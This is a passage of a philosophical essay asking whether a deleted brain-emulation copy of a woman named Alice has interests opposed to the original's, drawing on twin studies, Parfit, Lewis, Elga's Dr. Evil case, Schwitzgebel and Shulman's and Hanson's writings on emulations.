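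*Cooperation and competition as a function of zygosity* describes twins aged 7 to 9 who worked an apparatus to win marbles. When they had to take turns receiving the rewards, fraternal twins competed more, as the researchers had predicted. But when every success rewarded both children, identical twins were markedly more competitive, competing over which end of the apparatus to use. The study doesn't establish why, but both twins may have preferred the same end, in which case their shared taste would have made the conflict worse.

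Mark, Pike and colleagues (2016) compared 234 families with twins and 173 with non-twin siblings in *Using Twins to Better Understand Sibling Relationships*. They found no difference in average relationship quality between identical twins, fraternal twins and ordinary siblings. They relied on parents' reports about young children, which can miss a good deal, and the bond may change with age. Still, the result counts against assuming that greater genetic similarity always brings people closer.

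A survey of adult twins comes closest to the copy's situation. *Altruistic Behavior among Twins* (Tornero, Sánchez-Romera and colleagues, 2017) reports telephone interviews with 1,443 Spanish twins, whose average age was 56. They rated their agreement with the statement "I would sacrifice my life to save my twin's life" from 0 to 10. Identical twins averaged 7.91 and same-sex fraternal twins 7.44. Identical twins were no more willing than fraternal twins to fight for each other.

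These scores are high. If each twin stands to lose the same amount of life and nothing else is at stake, dying for the other makes sense under the formula only if d is greater than b, which means the other's life counts for more than one's own. Some of the twins may feel this way, but others may have said so because they felt they ought to, and they risked nothing by saying it on the telephone. Identical twins scored less than half a point higher than fraternal twins, whereas women scored about a point higher than men. Most of the reported willingness therefore seems to come from having a close sibling, identical or not. The question was also about saving a life, which Alice's plan does not do.

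A more basic reason twins are weak evidence about copies is that they don't start with the same values. Segal (2017), in *Twins Reared Together and Apart*, reports that the typical correlation between identical twins on personality scales was about 0.5, where 1 would be a perfect match, whether or not they had grown up together. When twins fail to cooperate, it may be because they care about different things. That explanation would not apply to the original and the copy in their first moments.

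Segal describes the extreme case of Jack and Oskar, identical twins whose parents separated when the boys were six months old. Jack grew up Jewish in Trinidad, and Oskar grew up Catholic in Nazi Germany. Oskar feared people would discover his Jewish roots and became very pro-German, while Jack feared people would discover his German roots and became very pro-British. The same response to fear had given them opposite loyalties, and when they first met at 20, they parted expecting never to see each other again. They later realized that each would have held the other's views if they had changed places. The original and the copy would have no such difference in upbringing.

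The comparison with twins could also overstate how close the original and the copy would feel. Twins who grew up together have usually spent decades helping and relying on each other, while the original and the copy remember one childhood with only one of them in it. Their similarity might partly make up for this. When Segal surveyed identical twins who had grown up apart, about 80% felt closer to each other, or more familiar, than best friends. Far fewer felt that way about the unrelated siblings they had grown up with. She thinks identical twins are drawn together by noticing how alike they are. The original and the copy might well be drawn together for the same reason, but one of them would have to die, and the twins in her survey didn't face that.

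## Whether the copy is someone else, and from what moment

Alice's copy has no past except hers, so the two are less obviously different people than twins who grew up apart. Step 4 of the objection is that the copy is still a different holder of her values from the first moment it exists. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, accepts that a person and an exact replica can be two people, but he denies that this matters as much as it seems to. If he is right, the copy has less reason to dread Monday than the objection implies.

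### Two journeys to Mars

Parfit imagines a scanner on Earth that records the exact state of every cell in a traveller's body while destroying the body. The recording takes three minutes to reach Mars by radio, and a second machine there builds an exactly similar body out of new matter. The man who wakes up on Mars seems to remember the traveller's life up to the moment he pressed the button, and has the cut on his lip from that morning's shave. Some people would call this the fastest way to travel, while others would say that the traveller dies and somebody just like him takes his place.

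After several years of such journeys, the traveller presses the button and finds himself still on Earth. An attendant explains that a new scanner records people without destroying them, and that in an hour he can talk to himself on Mars by video. But the scanner has damaged his heart, and he will die within a few days. Parfit calls this the Branch-Line Case. The main line is the life on Mars, which will last another forty years, and the man on Earth is on a branch that is about to end.

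The replica tries to console the dying man by promising to look after his wife and children and finish the book he is writing. The dying man admits that his replica can do all this as well as he could, but he finds it only a little consoling. When the man on Earth pinches himself, the man on Mars feels nothing. In Parfit's terms, the two men are qualitatively identical, meaning exactly alike, but not numerically identical, meaning one and the same person.

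Alice's copy is in the dying man's position, except that the newly made mind dies and the original lives on. That difference should matter little to Parfit, who gives physical continuity only slight importance. He argues that the dying man is wrong to take so little comfort, because being destroyed and replicated is "about as good as ordinary survival". Parfit (1987) returned to the Branch-Line Case and gave the same verdict. On this view, the copy's prospects on Monday would be about as good as those of anyone who expects to wake up on Tuesday.

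### Why identity might not matter

Parfit's main argument, in his 1971 article *Personal Identity*, uses a different operation, in which surgeons divide a man's brain and place each half in a new body. Both people who wake up have his character and seem to remember his life. If the surgeons had transplanted only one half and the other had perished, most people would agree that he had survived. Parfit asks how a double success could be a failure. But the man can hardly be one of the two people and not the other, since nothing favours either, and they are too separate for him to be both. Perhaps, strictly speaking, he is neither. Parfit thinks it would still be absurd for him to regard the operation as death, just as it would be absurd to refuse a drug that doubled one's years of life because one thought it was fatal.

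Speaks (2018), in *Personal identity and division*, adds some numbers. Suppose that each transplant has a 0.6 chance of working, and that the patient can have one half transplanted or both. If he continues to exist only when exactly one transplant works, his chances are:

- with one transplant: 0.6
- with two transplants: 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48.

Someone who cared only about identity would therefore choose one transplant. But if the patient has both, the chance that at least one person wakes up with his mind is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, and Speaks thinks it obvious that he should have both.

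Parfit concludes that what matters is Relation R, which consists of psychological connectedness and psychological continuity. Connectedness means direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or continuing to hold a belief. It comes in degrees, and is strong if, over any day, at least half as many links hold as in the lives of nearly all actual people. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Alice in her fifties may have few direct links to herself at the age of ten, but the chain between them is unbroken. Relation R may have any cause, including a scanner. On Parfit's view, Alice's identity over time just consists in this relation (with the right kind of cause), provided that it doesn't branch.

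Moore and Gottlieb's *Never forget where you came from* summarizes two views of self-concern. On the moderate view, Relation R justifies the special concern people have for their own futures, and on the extreme view nothing does. Either view would give the copy a reason to be calmer about Monday.

But the copy might accept the argument and be no calmer. The dying man on Earth knows all the facts about his replica and finds them only slightly consoling. Parfit points out that evolution would have favoured animals with a special concern for their own futures whether or not that concern was justified. He means that the concern being universal is no evidence that it is justified, but this is also a reason to expect the copy's fear to survive a good argument. If Alice had lived comfortably with Parfit's view for thirty years, her copy might be comfortable with it too, but she could not infer this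 just from the copy remembering the argument.

### Descendants and siblings

The argument from division also takes the point of view of someone who has not divided yet. On Friday evening, Alice can expect two future minds that will both remember her life and carry out her intentions. Shulman's term for them is copy-descendants. If either survives, she keeps what Parfit thinks matters, and it may be reasonable for her to care about both as she would about herself. On Monday, after the division, the original is more like a sibling to the copy than a future self.

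Parfit (1993) points out that psychological continuity is transitive only if one follows it in a single direction in time, which supports this distinction. The person before a division is continuous with each of the two people after it, but they are not continuous with each other. To trace a path from Monday's copy to Monday's Alice, one would have to go back to Friday and then forward again. The forward part of that path includes none of the copy's thoughts since Friday.

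Suppose on Friday someone offers to pay the original a thousand pounds if the copy spends its first hour with toothache. Alice might treat this as a trade within her own future, like a painful visit to the dentist that saves her trouble later. An hour after the copying, the copy has had the toothache and the original has the money. The copy might say it remembers agreeing to this, but it could not say it had benefited.

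*Fission, sameness, and survival* argues that Parfit cannot keep the branches apart like this, because Relation R holds across the branches of a duplicated person as well as along them. It calls this "interbranch survival". This would help Alice if it were a kind of survival worth wanting, but the copy would survive in a woman who was at home all weekend and had none of its experiences. The article regards the result as a difficulty for Parfit, and one possibility it raises is that Relation R fails to capture what people ordinarily mean by survival.

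Parfit can still say that the dying man loses very little, because the replica on Mars continues nearly everything in his mind except what has happened since the scan. This explains why a sibling can be almost as good as a descendant, but only while little time has passed since the scan.

### What two people can want before they separate

David Lewis argues that we can accept that Relation R is what matters and still keep the common-sense belief that identity is what matters. He treats a person as a series of brief stages joined by Relation R. Just as two roads can share a stretch before they fork, he says, two people share their stages before a division, so there are already two people even then.

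Suppose one of the two dies soon after the division and the other lives for many years. Parfit objected that the survivor's later stages are not stages of the one who dies, so if she wanted to live, the other's survival does not give her what she wanted. Lewis replied in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"* (1983) that she could not have had an ordinary wish for her own survival before the division. The shared stage did the thinking for both of them, and a single thought could not be a selfish wish for one to survive and also a selfish wish for the other to survive.

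If they knew they were going to divide, they could only have a plural wish. Lewis distinguishes two versions:

- the weak wish: let at least one of us survive
- the strong wish: let all of us survive.

Lewis thinks the weak wish is closer to what people want. If the strong wish were what mattered, even the person who lived for many years would have failed to get what she wanted, since she and the other person had the same wish. But she clearly did get it. Lewis offers a test, adapted from a novel by Justin Leiber. An insurance company records your mind from time to time and, if you have a fatal accident, plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. If this would more or less satisfy your wish to survive, your wish is mostly the weak one.

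People who don't expect to divide can share the thought "let me survive", but Lewis says nothing can satisfy it, because "me" falsely presupposes that there is only one of them. He concludes that they must have the weak wish too, and so must everyone else.

This explains why Alice's approval on Friday can be sincere and still be a poor guide to what the copy will want on Monday. Her plan completely satisfies the weak wish, which on Lewis's account she has on behalf of both the people who share her thoughts. After the copying, they no longer share any stages, so the copy can think "let me survive" and refer to itself alone. It still has the weak wish, which the original's survival satisfies, but it can also have this selfish wish, which nobody could have on Friday. Lewis's argument gives Alice no reason to think that the selfish wish will be the weaker of the two.

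### The forgotten party

*The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson's book about a future economy of emulated workers, predicts that most of them will be temporary copies, deleted after a short task. In *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson compares their situation to arriving at a party knowing that you will not remember it. You could tell yourself that you are about to die, or just that you won't remember what you did. Similarly, a short-term copy can think of itself as a creature with a short life, or as part of something larger that will not remember this part. Hanson expects emulations to take the second attitude because it helps them get along.

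That is a prediction about which attitudes will spread, and an attitude can spread because it is useful to employers. The same pressures might instead produce workers who regard deletion as death and accept it, like the soldier in Shulman's comparison.

Parfit has a more modest example, which Speaks quotes at length. Parfit had taken sleeping pills that leave people awake for a while but with no later memory of the last half hour before sleep. During that half hour, he writes, he was on a psychological branch line that would end when he fell asleep. If he solved a practical problem, he would not remember his decision when he woke, so he had to write to himself as if to someone else. He once found such a letter under his razor. The copy's report to Alice is like this letter.

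Few people would find the pill terrifying. Speaks notes that the man who takes the pill never exists at the same time as the man who wakes up, whereas the dying traveller overlaps with his replica, but he doubts that this difference matters much. In another of Parfit's cases, a student divides his mind during an exam to work on two calculations at once, and nobody finds that terrifying either. But the student's two streams of thought come together again and he remembers both, while Alice's copy will never rejoin anyone.

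It is also odd to call the copy's deletion "forgetting". The guest forgets a party he attended, but on Tuesday Alice has no year of study to forget, because only the copy experienced it, and the copy no longer exists. A follower of Parfit could reply that this is only a point about the word, since the guest in the morning has no more psychological connection to the party than Alice has to the study. But the party example is reassuring partly because the guest keeps the same body and brain. Parfit's view treats these facts as nearly irrelevant, so his followers should not rely on them for comfort.

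For the comparison to be exact, the drug would have to store the complete state of the guest's brain when he arrived and restore it in the morning, perhaps halfway through a thought. Ordinary drinking doesn't reset the brain this way. Sider (2018) points out in *Asymmetric personal identity* that a drunkard's amnesia leaves confused and embarrassing images behind, that he becomes drunk gradually, and that the evening affects his daytime life.

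Sider contrasts the drunkard with a version of Walter Mitty, the daydreaming husband in James Thurber's story, who gets up every night and fights crime. At night he remembers his dull suburban days, but during the day he knows nothing about the nights. Sider judges that the crime-fighter used to be the suburban man, but that the suburban man will not be the crime-fighter. Sider thinks that if someone told the suburban Mitty about his nights, he would see the crime-fighter as a lucky person living out his dream.

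Sider explains this by saying that different relations connect people to their pasts and to their futures. Memory connects them to their pasts. Anticipation is one of the relations that connect them to their futures, and the philosopher J. David Velleman describes it as expecting an experience that will include a memory of having been expected. The copy has every connection to Friday's Alice that a person has to her own past. But on Monday morning it cannot anticipate the original's Tuesday in Velleman's sense, because on Tuesday the original will not remember the copy's expectation. Friday's Alice could anticipate waking up inside the computer, and also waking up at home.

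By this test, the guest at Hanson's party cannot anticipate the next morning either. His case is like the copy's in that respect, but the likeness could be a reason to worry more about amnesia rather than less about deletion. Perhaps people are too casual about complete amnesia because the only ones who ever comment on it are those who woke up afterwards.

Hanson himself gives an example of how much such testimony can miss. A worker remembers twenty years in which he worked two hours a day and had the rest free. In fact he made a thousand copies of himself every day, only one of which went on to the next day, and over those years he was working well over 99% of the time.

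### An hour and a thousand years

Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, asks how much a person would lose by being restored from an old backup. He imagines a conscious AI neighbour called Shriya, who has ordinary human emotions and makes a backup every year. She dies in a parachuting accident, and a week later a new Shriya arrives, restored from a backup made five months earlier. To her it feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke up in August, and she will have to retake her knitting course. Schwitzgebel wonders whether this is death or something more like amnesia.

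He then considers older backups. With a ten-year-old backup, a woman of thirty-five comes back as she was at twenty-five. If Shriya's last backup were from age five, he thinks the accident would be much more like death, because the child would probably grow into a very different person. He suggests that death might be a matter of degree.

The copy likewise loses more in a longer consultation. In a very short one that Hanson describes, someone says there are secret reasons to invade a country, so you send a copy of yourself into a safe to examine them. The copy reports only whether there is a good reason. Deleting it then erases an hour or so of thought, about as much as Parfit lost to his sleeping pill. Alice's copy loses a year, which is between Shriya's five months and her ten years.

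A copy that had reflected for a thousand years would be in a very different position. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of a mind's direct connections to Friday disappear every ten years. The copy would keep:

- after an hour: practically all of them
- after a year: about 93%
- after ten years: 50%
- after thirty years: 12.5%
- after a thousand years: less than one part in a billion billion billion.

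Real memories don't fade so regularly, and a mind on a computer might keep them better. Each day would connect to the next, so continuity would hold throughout, but connectedness to Friday would weaken. By the end, almost nothing in the copy's mind would survive in a woman who has lived one weekend since Friday. Parfit holds that connectedness is the more important of the two parts of Relation R, so his theory implies that deletion becomes worse for the copy the longer it runs.

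These comparisons measure what would disappear from the copy's past but leave out the future it would have had, which is as long in its first hour as at any later time. Parfit's followers can ignore that future if the original has one nearly as good from the copy's point of view. Anyone who thinks identity matters will count it in full and conclude that even the copy in the safe loses a great deal.

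Schwitzgebel's discussion also shows that backups may be less comforting than they seem. Suppose the police charge the restored Shriya with a crime that the earlier one committed in July. She could answer that if someone had put the March backup into a second body straight away, that second Shriya would not be responsible for what the first one did, and that her own case differs only because she had to wait until August. This argument might keep her out of prison, but it implies that the Shriya who went parachuting is dead and that the restored Shriya is a sibling who inherited her possessions. One could reply that the delay matters, because there was never more than one Shriya at a time. That reply doesn't help Alice's copy, because the original has been there all weekend.

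### Views on which the copy is plainly someone else

Parfit's argument will seem irrelevant to people who think a person is a physical thing. On what he calls the physical criterion, someone continues to exist only if enough of their brain does, so scanning and rebuilding a traveller kills him. Animalists, who hold that each of us is a human organism, reach the same result. Alice's case is even simpler for them than the traveller's, because her brain and body stay at home all weekend and the copy has no human body.

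Moore and Gottlieb quote the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who says that minds consist in patterns of activity, but that these patterns are less portable than people often suppose because they depend on a particular physical and biological basis. This might mean that no computer could run a copy of Alice at all. Moore and Gottlieb also suggest that a theory of rational self-concern may only need to work for realistic lives, which so far don't involve teletransportation. If a computer could run a copy of Alice, these views would make step 4 true without further argument.

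Non-reductionists think that personal identity involves some further fact beyond physical and psychological continuity, such as a soul. There is no obvious reason why scanning Alice's brain would make her soul leave it, so the copy would presumably have a different soul, or none. The copy's memories of Alice's childhood would then be what Parfit calls quasi-memories, which are caused in the right way by an experience that may have been someone else's. He imagines a woman, Jane, who has never been to Italy but vividly remembers lightning striking a bell tower in Venice, because she has received some of Paul's memories. Nobody would expect these memories to make Jane care less about her own life, although she has only a few of Paul's memories and the copy has all of Alice's.

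Parfit argues against non-reductionism with another series of operations. In the first case, surgeons replace a few of a man's cells so that he becomes slightly more like Greta Garbo. In each later case they replace more, and in the last they destroy him entirely and build a replica of Garbo. It is hard to believe that any single cell makes the difference between life and death. Parfit concludes that in the middle cases there is no answer to whether the man survives. This conclusion does not cast doubt on step 4, which leaves open who, if anyone, is the person who existed on Friday.

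The view most opposed to step 4 is that Alice is now one person with two bodies and a divided mind. Parfit considered something like this in 1971 and did not think it absurd, but he rejected it for people who go on to live separately. Two such people could live at opposite ends of the earth and not recognize each other if they met, and he thought it would become "intolerable" to deny that they were different people.

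Philosophers disagree about whether a person can survive as a copy. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 40% accepted or leaned towards the view that a teletransporter using new matter kills the traveller, and about 35% favoured survival. More than half thought that replacing a brain with a digital emulation would be death, and a little over a quarter thought it would be survival. Neither case leaves an original alongside the copy, so a philosopher could answer "survival" to both and still think that Alice and her copy are two people on Monday.

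### When their interests part

Even if the original and the copy are two people, their interests might begin to differ at the copy's first moment, at the first experience only one of them has, or when the copy learns that it is the copy.

Wei Dai, in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, describes a case in which the first two answers come apart. You learn that you and the rest of humanity live in a simulation, and that a hundred identical copies of it are running in different places. They have the same program and the same inputs, so they will never differ. The organization that runs them is short of money, and you can choose what it does:

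- Option A: it shuts down 99 copies and keeps one running until the end of the universe.
- Option B: it gambles its remaining money, with a 1% chance of keeping all hundred running and a 99% chance of having to shut them all down.

The expected number of surviving copies is one in either case. Dai prefers A, because it seems to him that destroying some identical copies does little harm as long as one survives. He calls this intuition "identical copy immortality" and admits he does not know how to fit it into an ethical theory.

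One commenter calculates that your own simulation has a 1% chance of surviving under either A or B. The chance that at least one copy survives is 100% under A and 1% under B. A person who wanted only their own simulation to continue would have no reason to prefer either option. Many people would choose A, so they seem to want something else as well. But A also saves humanity from a 99% chance of disappearing, so they may be choosing it for everyone's sake. The case would test self-concern better if the simulation had only one inhabitant.

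Another commenter gives the second answer, treating two synchronized copies as one individual in two places who begins to become two if someone tortures one of the copies. Supporters of this answer can say that until the copies differ, there is only one stream of experience, and neither copy can want anything at the other's expense. The first answer seems better if a copy wants its own particular run of the program to continue, because shutting down that run frustrates the wish whatever is happening elsewhere.

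Alice does not have to settle this, because the first two answers give nearly the same moment. Her copy wakes up in a computer while she is at home, so they have different experiences almost at once. To fit a year into the time between Friday evening and Monday morning, the copy must also think nearly 150 times as fast as she does. In the time Alice takes one breath, it may have spent several minutes considering its situation.

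The third answer can put the date much later. Elga's 2004 paper *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* describes a villain, Dr. Evil, who is about to destroy the Earth from a battlestation on the moon. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, sends him a message saying that it has built a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation. The duplicate is reading the same message and having exactly the same experiences, and the Force will torture him if he does not surrender within ten minutes. Dr. Evil doesn't care about the welfare of duplicates, but he cannot tell whether he is Dr. Evil or the duplicate, and he thinks his plans are not worth the risk of torture.

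Elga argues that he should give equal credence to being Dr. Evil and to being the duplicate, and should therefore surrender. His argument uses a simpler case, in which researchers duplicate a sleeping man called Al and also toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads. Al knows all this when he wakes up. Elga makes three claims about what he should then believe:

1. The chance of heads is 10%.
2. If Al learned that he was the original, he should still think the chance of heads was 10%.
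3. If he learned only that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, he should still think the chance was 10%.

By the second claim, "tails and I am Al" is nine times as likely as "heads and I am Al". By the third, "tails and I am the duplicate" is also nine times as likely as "heads and I am Al". So the two tails possibilities are equally likely. They total 90%, so each is 45%, and each heads possibility is 5%. Al should therefore be 50% confident that he is Al.

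The third claim is the controversial one. Elga defends it with a variation in which the coin determines who wakes up, Al after heads and the duplicate after tails. He says that whoever wakes has no new evidence about the coin, since someone was going to wake up feeling just like this. Marcoci (2018), in *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil*, argues that Elga's reasoning repeats the mistake of contestants in the Monty Hall problem who stay with their first door after the host has opened a losing one. Weatherson, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, says that principles like Elga's usually rest on confusing uncertainty with risk, in this case having no idea which of two people you are with knowing that the odds are even.

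The exact odds don't matter much for Alice's purposes. Suppose again that she and the copy wake up in identical bedrooms and neither knows which one they are. Deleting the copy would do 12 units of impersonal good, and the copy would lose 20 units, on the scale used earlier, by dying. The plan scores +12 for the original and −8 for the copy. Someone who thinks they are equally likely to be either expects to lose 10, so the plan scores +2 for them. Both favour it, and would do so as long as each put the chance of being the copy below 60%.

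Then a voice tells the copy that it is the copy. Its score falls to −8 and it changes its mind, although its values are the same and Monday's plan was always to delete it and spare the original. While it was uncertain, it averaged the outcomes for the original and the copy, though it was only ever the copy. It might later have some obligation to follow a policy that both favoured before they knew which was which, but it would no longer want to.

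Dr. Evil's interests conflict with his duplicate's in the same way throughout the ten minutes. Surrender saves the duplicate from torture but ends the real Dr. Evil's plans. The Force's trick works because he doesn't know which result applies to him, and a reliable message that he is the one on the moon would ruin it. Elga also worries that Dr. Evil could protect himself in advance by creating hundreds of brains in the same mental state, each of which would be tortured if it surrendered. He would then think he was probably one of those brains and refuse. The Force could respond with thousands of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions. Each round would change what Dr. Evil ought to do, but not how bad surrender would be for the real Dr. Evil.

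On the third answer, therefore, the copy can begin to act on the conflict once it learns that it is the copy. Alice could delay that discovery by keeping the copy in a simulated bedroom all year, and delete it before it found out. It would probably cooperate, but she would be relying on it not knowing that the deletion it had agreed to was its own.

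## What the copy loses and what could make it willing

A copy that knows it is the copy can ask what it stands to lose on Monday. According to step 6 of the objection, its values favour, among other things, its own continued existence. But the copy wants many things, and some of them will go well without it because the original will look after them. How strongly its values favour survival depends on the things the original will not look after.

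### What the original can carry on

Perry (1976), in *The Importance of Being Identical*, asks why people care about their own futures in a way they don't care about anyone else's. Much of his answer concerns their projects. Someone halfway through writing a book wants to be alive next year partly because nobody else is likely to finish it. If another person had the same project and could carry it out equally well, the writer would lose this reason for wanting to live. Perry thinks someone else could in principle take over most of a person's projects.

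*The Importance of Being Identical (?)* (2005), lecture notes on the same idea, compares survival with having biological eyes. Eyes matter because people see with them, and someone whose artificial eyes worked just as well would have lost little. Parfit writes in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* that Perry doesn't think a replica would be the original person but does think replication would be as good as surviving.

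The original is about as good a substitute for the copy as possible. She has the copy's training and its old loyalties, and she will go on seeing the same patients and visiting the same mother. If the copy wanted something on Friday only for its result, it can usually leave that to her.

The copy can't rely on Alice in the same way for things it began to want later. It may have spent part of its year on a history of the disease that Alice never thought of writing. She will continue this only if she hears about it and comes to care about it, and reading a report on a Monday morning probably won't be enough to make her care. The copy also remembers the projects Alice has abandoned. If it has become convinced that the research matters more than anything else, but suspects that she will read its report and still choose her family, it can't console itself with the thought that the research will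 continue.

### What nobody can carry on for it

A parent may dread that their children will suffer after the parent dies. The lecture notes distinguish this vicarious dread from people's dread of their own pain. Similarly, the copy may be glad that Alice will swim in the sea this summer, but this is different from looking forward to a swim of its own.

Weber, writing about people's concern for their own futures, argues that it is possible to anticipate someone else's experiences. If so, the copy could perhaps look forward to the original's summer even though they are two people. It would still need some relation to her that made this sensible. A person who looks forward to a holiday will usually remember their present thoughts when it comes, but the original will know nothing of the copy's year except what the copy wrote down.

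Relationships are partly a matter of experience too. The copy loves Alice's mother and wants somebody to look after her, which the original can still do if the copy is deleted. The copy also wants to sit in her kitchen again, and the original can't do that for it. But copying had already frustrated this wish, because the copy is inside a computer and the mother already has an Alice. Sparing the copy would give it a chance of seeing her only if she wanted to know it.

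Bernard Williams's idea of a categorical desire helps explain which of the copy's desires give it a reason to live. Many desires are conditional on being alive. A man who expects to be alive next week wants not to have a toothache then, but this gives him no reason to stay alive, since dying would also prevent the toothache. In *Problems of the Self* (1973), Williams calls a desire categorical if it does not depend on the assumption that one will be alive. Such a desire can settle the question for someone wondering whether to go on living.

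Williams's example of a person who has run out of such desires is Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. An elixir of life has kept her at forty-two for three hundred years. Everything that could happen to a woman of her character has already happened to her. She is bored and indifferent, and she refuses to take the elixir again.

The copy inherits Alice's categorical desires, so it has reasons to live from its first moment. Perry's argument removes some of these reasons. The wish for a cure is categorical, but it gives the copy a reason to live only if the copy's living would help bring about the cure. The argument does not affect first-person categorical desires, such as a wish to find the cure oneself, so step 6 is most secure when it relies on these.

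The copy may also want to go on living as an end in itself. Many people would probably want this even if they couldn't name anything they still had to do. Telling the copy that its projects will be taken care of wouldn't satisfy this wish, because the wish doesn't depend on having projects.

### Storing, merging or running on

Alice has other options on Monday, and they would spare the copy some of these losses.

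| What the copy wants | Deletion | Storage | Merging with the original | Continued running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cure for the disease | The original can work on it | The original can work on it | The original works on it with a year's extra knowledge | Both can work on it |
| Progress on its own new projects | Only if the original takes them up | They wait for a restart | The original remembers them and may take them up | It continues them itself |
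| More experiences of its own | None | None before a restart | Yes, if the merged Alice is its future self | Yes |
| Time with Alice's mother | None | None before a restart | Yes, on the same condition | Only if her mother agrees |
| To go on living | Fails | Depends on a restart | Depends on whether merging is survival | Succeeds |

Merging would let the copy anticipate Tuesday in Velleman's sense, because the merged Alice would remember the copy's expectation. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, imagine an artificial mind that splits into a million minds on 1 November. Each collects a cookie from the state and then votes. On 3 November they merge into one being that remembers all of this, owns a million cookies and looks forward to its candidate's inauguration.

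None of the million seems to have much reason to dread the merger, but Alice's copy might have more, depending on how the merging works. If Alice still loves medicine and her copy has come to despise it, the merged mind can't simply keep both attitudes. If Alice's attitudes always win, the copy will have contributed little more than detailed information.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest preserving the states of early AI systems so that people can compensate them later, when there is less need for strict safety measures. Alice could likewise store her copy until computing became cheaper, but the copy would have to trust her and her heirs to remember it.

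Keeping the copy running might take fewer resources than it seems. Suppose Alice has thirty years left. At the speed that fits a year into a weekend, the copy could live for thirty years in about eleven weeks. Or she could slow it down to her own speed. If computing power is proportional to speed, the copy would then need less than a hundredth of the computing power it used over the weekend. Deleting the copy does less good when keeping it takes fewer resources.

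The possibility of a long future also makes deletion a greater loss. Schwitzgebel and Garza say that if a being splits into five and someone kills one of them ten minutes later, this seems less of a tragedy than the death of a unique person. But they compare a woman of eighty, who has ten years left, with an artificial twin who has a thousand, and think the twin's death would arguably be worse. Both comparisons apply to a copy like Alice's, which has a close duplicate and could outlive her by centuries.

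### Copies that agree as they are

A copy may know all this and still accept deletion without any change in its values, for example because it cares enough about something else. Shulman puts the number of times his soldier might die for her country at "a hundred million". Each copy dies only once, so the figure refers to a hundred million soldiers who each make the same decision.

The large number of deletions makes the soldier's decision harder to explain. Suppose she has the weights from Alice's earlier example, so that she would give up 5 units of further life only for more than 20 units of impersonal good. Winning the war is worth a billion units and takes a hundred million deletions, so each deletion contributes 10 units on average. She would gladly die if her death alone would win the war. She would also vote for the whole plan, including her own death, because a billion is far more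 than 20. But once the plan was under way, escaping would be better by her own values, because the country would lose 10 units and she would avoid a loss that she counts as 20.

Shulman's soldier must therefore care less about her own life than this, or have a sense of duty that doesn't weigh each death separately. The purpose of the death also matters. Alice's copy might die for a cure but refuse to die so that Alice can use the computer for her tax return.

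A broad view of survival could also make the copy willing, as it does for people who regard deletion as a kind of forgetting. Schwitzgebel and Garza mention Christopher Grau's suggestion that easily duplicated artificial minds might have a less vivid sense of where the self ends. They might then find it natural for one of them to give way to another. Alice has been the only Alice for more than fifty years, so her copy is unlikely to start with this attitude unless Alice had already reached it through philosophy or temperament.

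Other people are not very attached to continued life. Elina Makropulos is one example, but a happier person might feel that she has done what she wanted to do. Her copy could accept deletion without a cause to die for and without believing that it survives in the original.

Gratitude is less likely to help. Schwitzgebel and Garza describe a robot that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After two years, its owner would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription. When the robot objects, the owner replies that it owes its existence to him and should be thankful for the time it has had. They compare him to a couple who kill their child on his ninth birthday to buy a boat, and point out that he had eight happy years. Similarly, the copy might be very glad of its year and still want another.

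To predict the copy's answer, Alice would have to know which of these people she is. She would need to know whether she wants the disease cured or wants to cure it herself, and whether she would give up her life for only a modest benefit. If she is calm about death, she would also need to know whether she would stay calm once the date was set. A frightening biopsy might have taught her more about this than years of reading philosophy, but many people in their fifties have had neither experience.

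She could find out by making a trial copy and asking it. But by then somebody would exist who might say no.

### Choosing people whose copies agree

Employers in Shulman's future would have an easier problem than Alice, because they could look for people whose copies are willing. The members of his superorganisms must be ready to sacrifice themselves, but he says their reasons don't matter. Some might be patriots and others followers of Parfit. Employers could check copies' loyalty through exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of their software.

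Competition would then multiply the willing ones. Shulman expects cheap copying to drive wages down until they barely pay for the hardware an emulation runs on. At that point, even a modest productivity advantage lets one lineage outbid the others, and emulations that insist on staying alive may be unable to afford it. He gives the example of a surprise attack that would destroy the enemy but provoke retaliation that kills 90% of the attacker's population. Self-concerned individuals would regard this as a disaster, but a superorganism would regard it as no worse than a normal day's deletions, since it could soon replace the dead.

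Selection of this kind can make almost a whole population of copies willing without changing anyone's mind. Suppose only one person in a thousand would have copies willing to be deleted. If employers make a million copies of her and one of each of the other 999 people, about 99.9% of all copies will accept deletion. That high rate would result from whom the employers chose to copy, so it wouldn't be evidence that copies of the other 999, who probably include Alice, would agree.

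Alice could, however, choose which of her moods to copy. In Shulman's scenario, employers save a worker at peak productivity. Alice could save herself when she is most willing to be deleted, perhaps late at night after a funeral, when her own life seems small compared with the disease. The copy would be exact, and nobody would have tampered with it, but it would share values that Alice might not recognize as her own the next morning. Its mood would also have to last for a year. Shulman's short-lived workers avoid this problem because their employers delete them before a mood can pass.

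In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Robin Hanson doubts that shared values would improve coordination as much as Shulman expects, since "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". Keeping values the same is also difficult. A mind's values may not be stored in a small, separate file that can be copied and checked, and when copies adapt to different tasks, their values may drift apart along with their skills. An employer could prevent this by allowing only brief copies of one central emulation. But then it would be hard to combine what the copies had learned, and an emulation that was best on average might be much worse at each job than a specialist.

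Hanson also points out that evolution and culture have long been fitting human minds for loyal teamwork, so pushing them further would probably make them worse at something else, such as thinking flexibly. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade could secure most of Shulman's benefits more cheaply, and that emulations would need property rights anyway to stop copies of other people from robbing or enslaving them. Just as farmers have faced starvation if their land did not feed them, an emulation could live until it could no longer pay for its hardware, on terms accepted before the copying.

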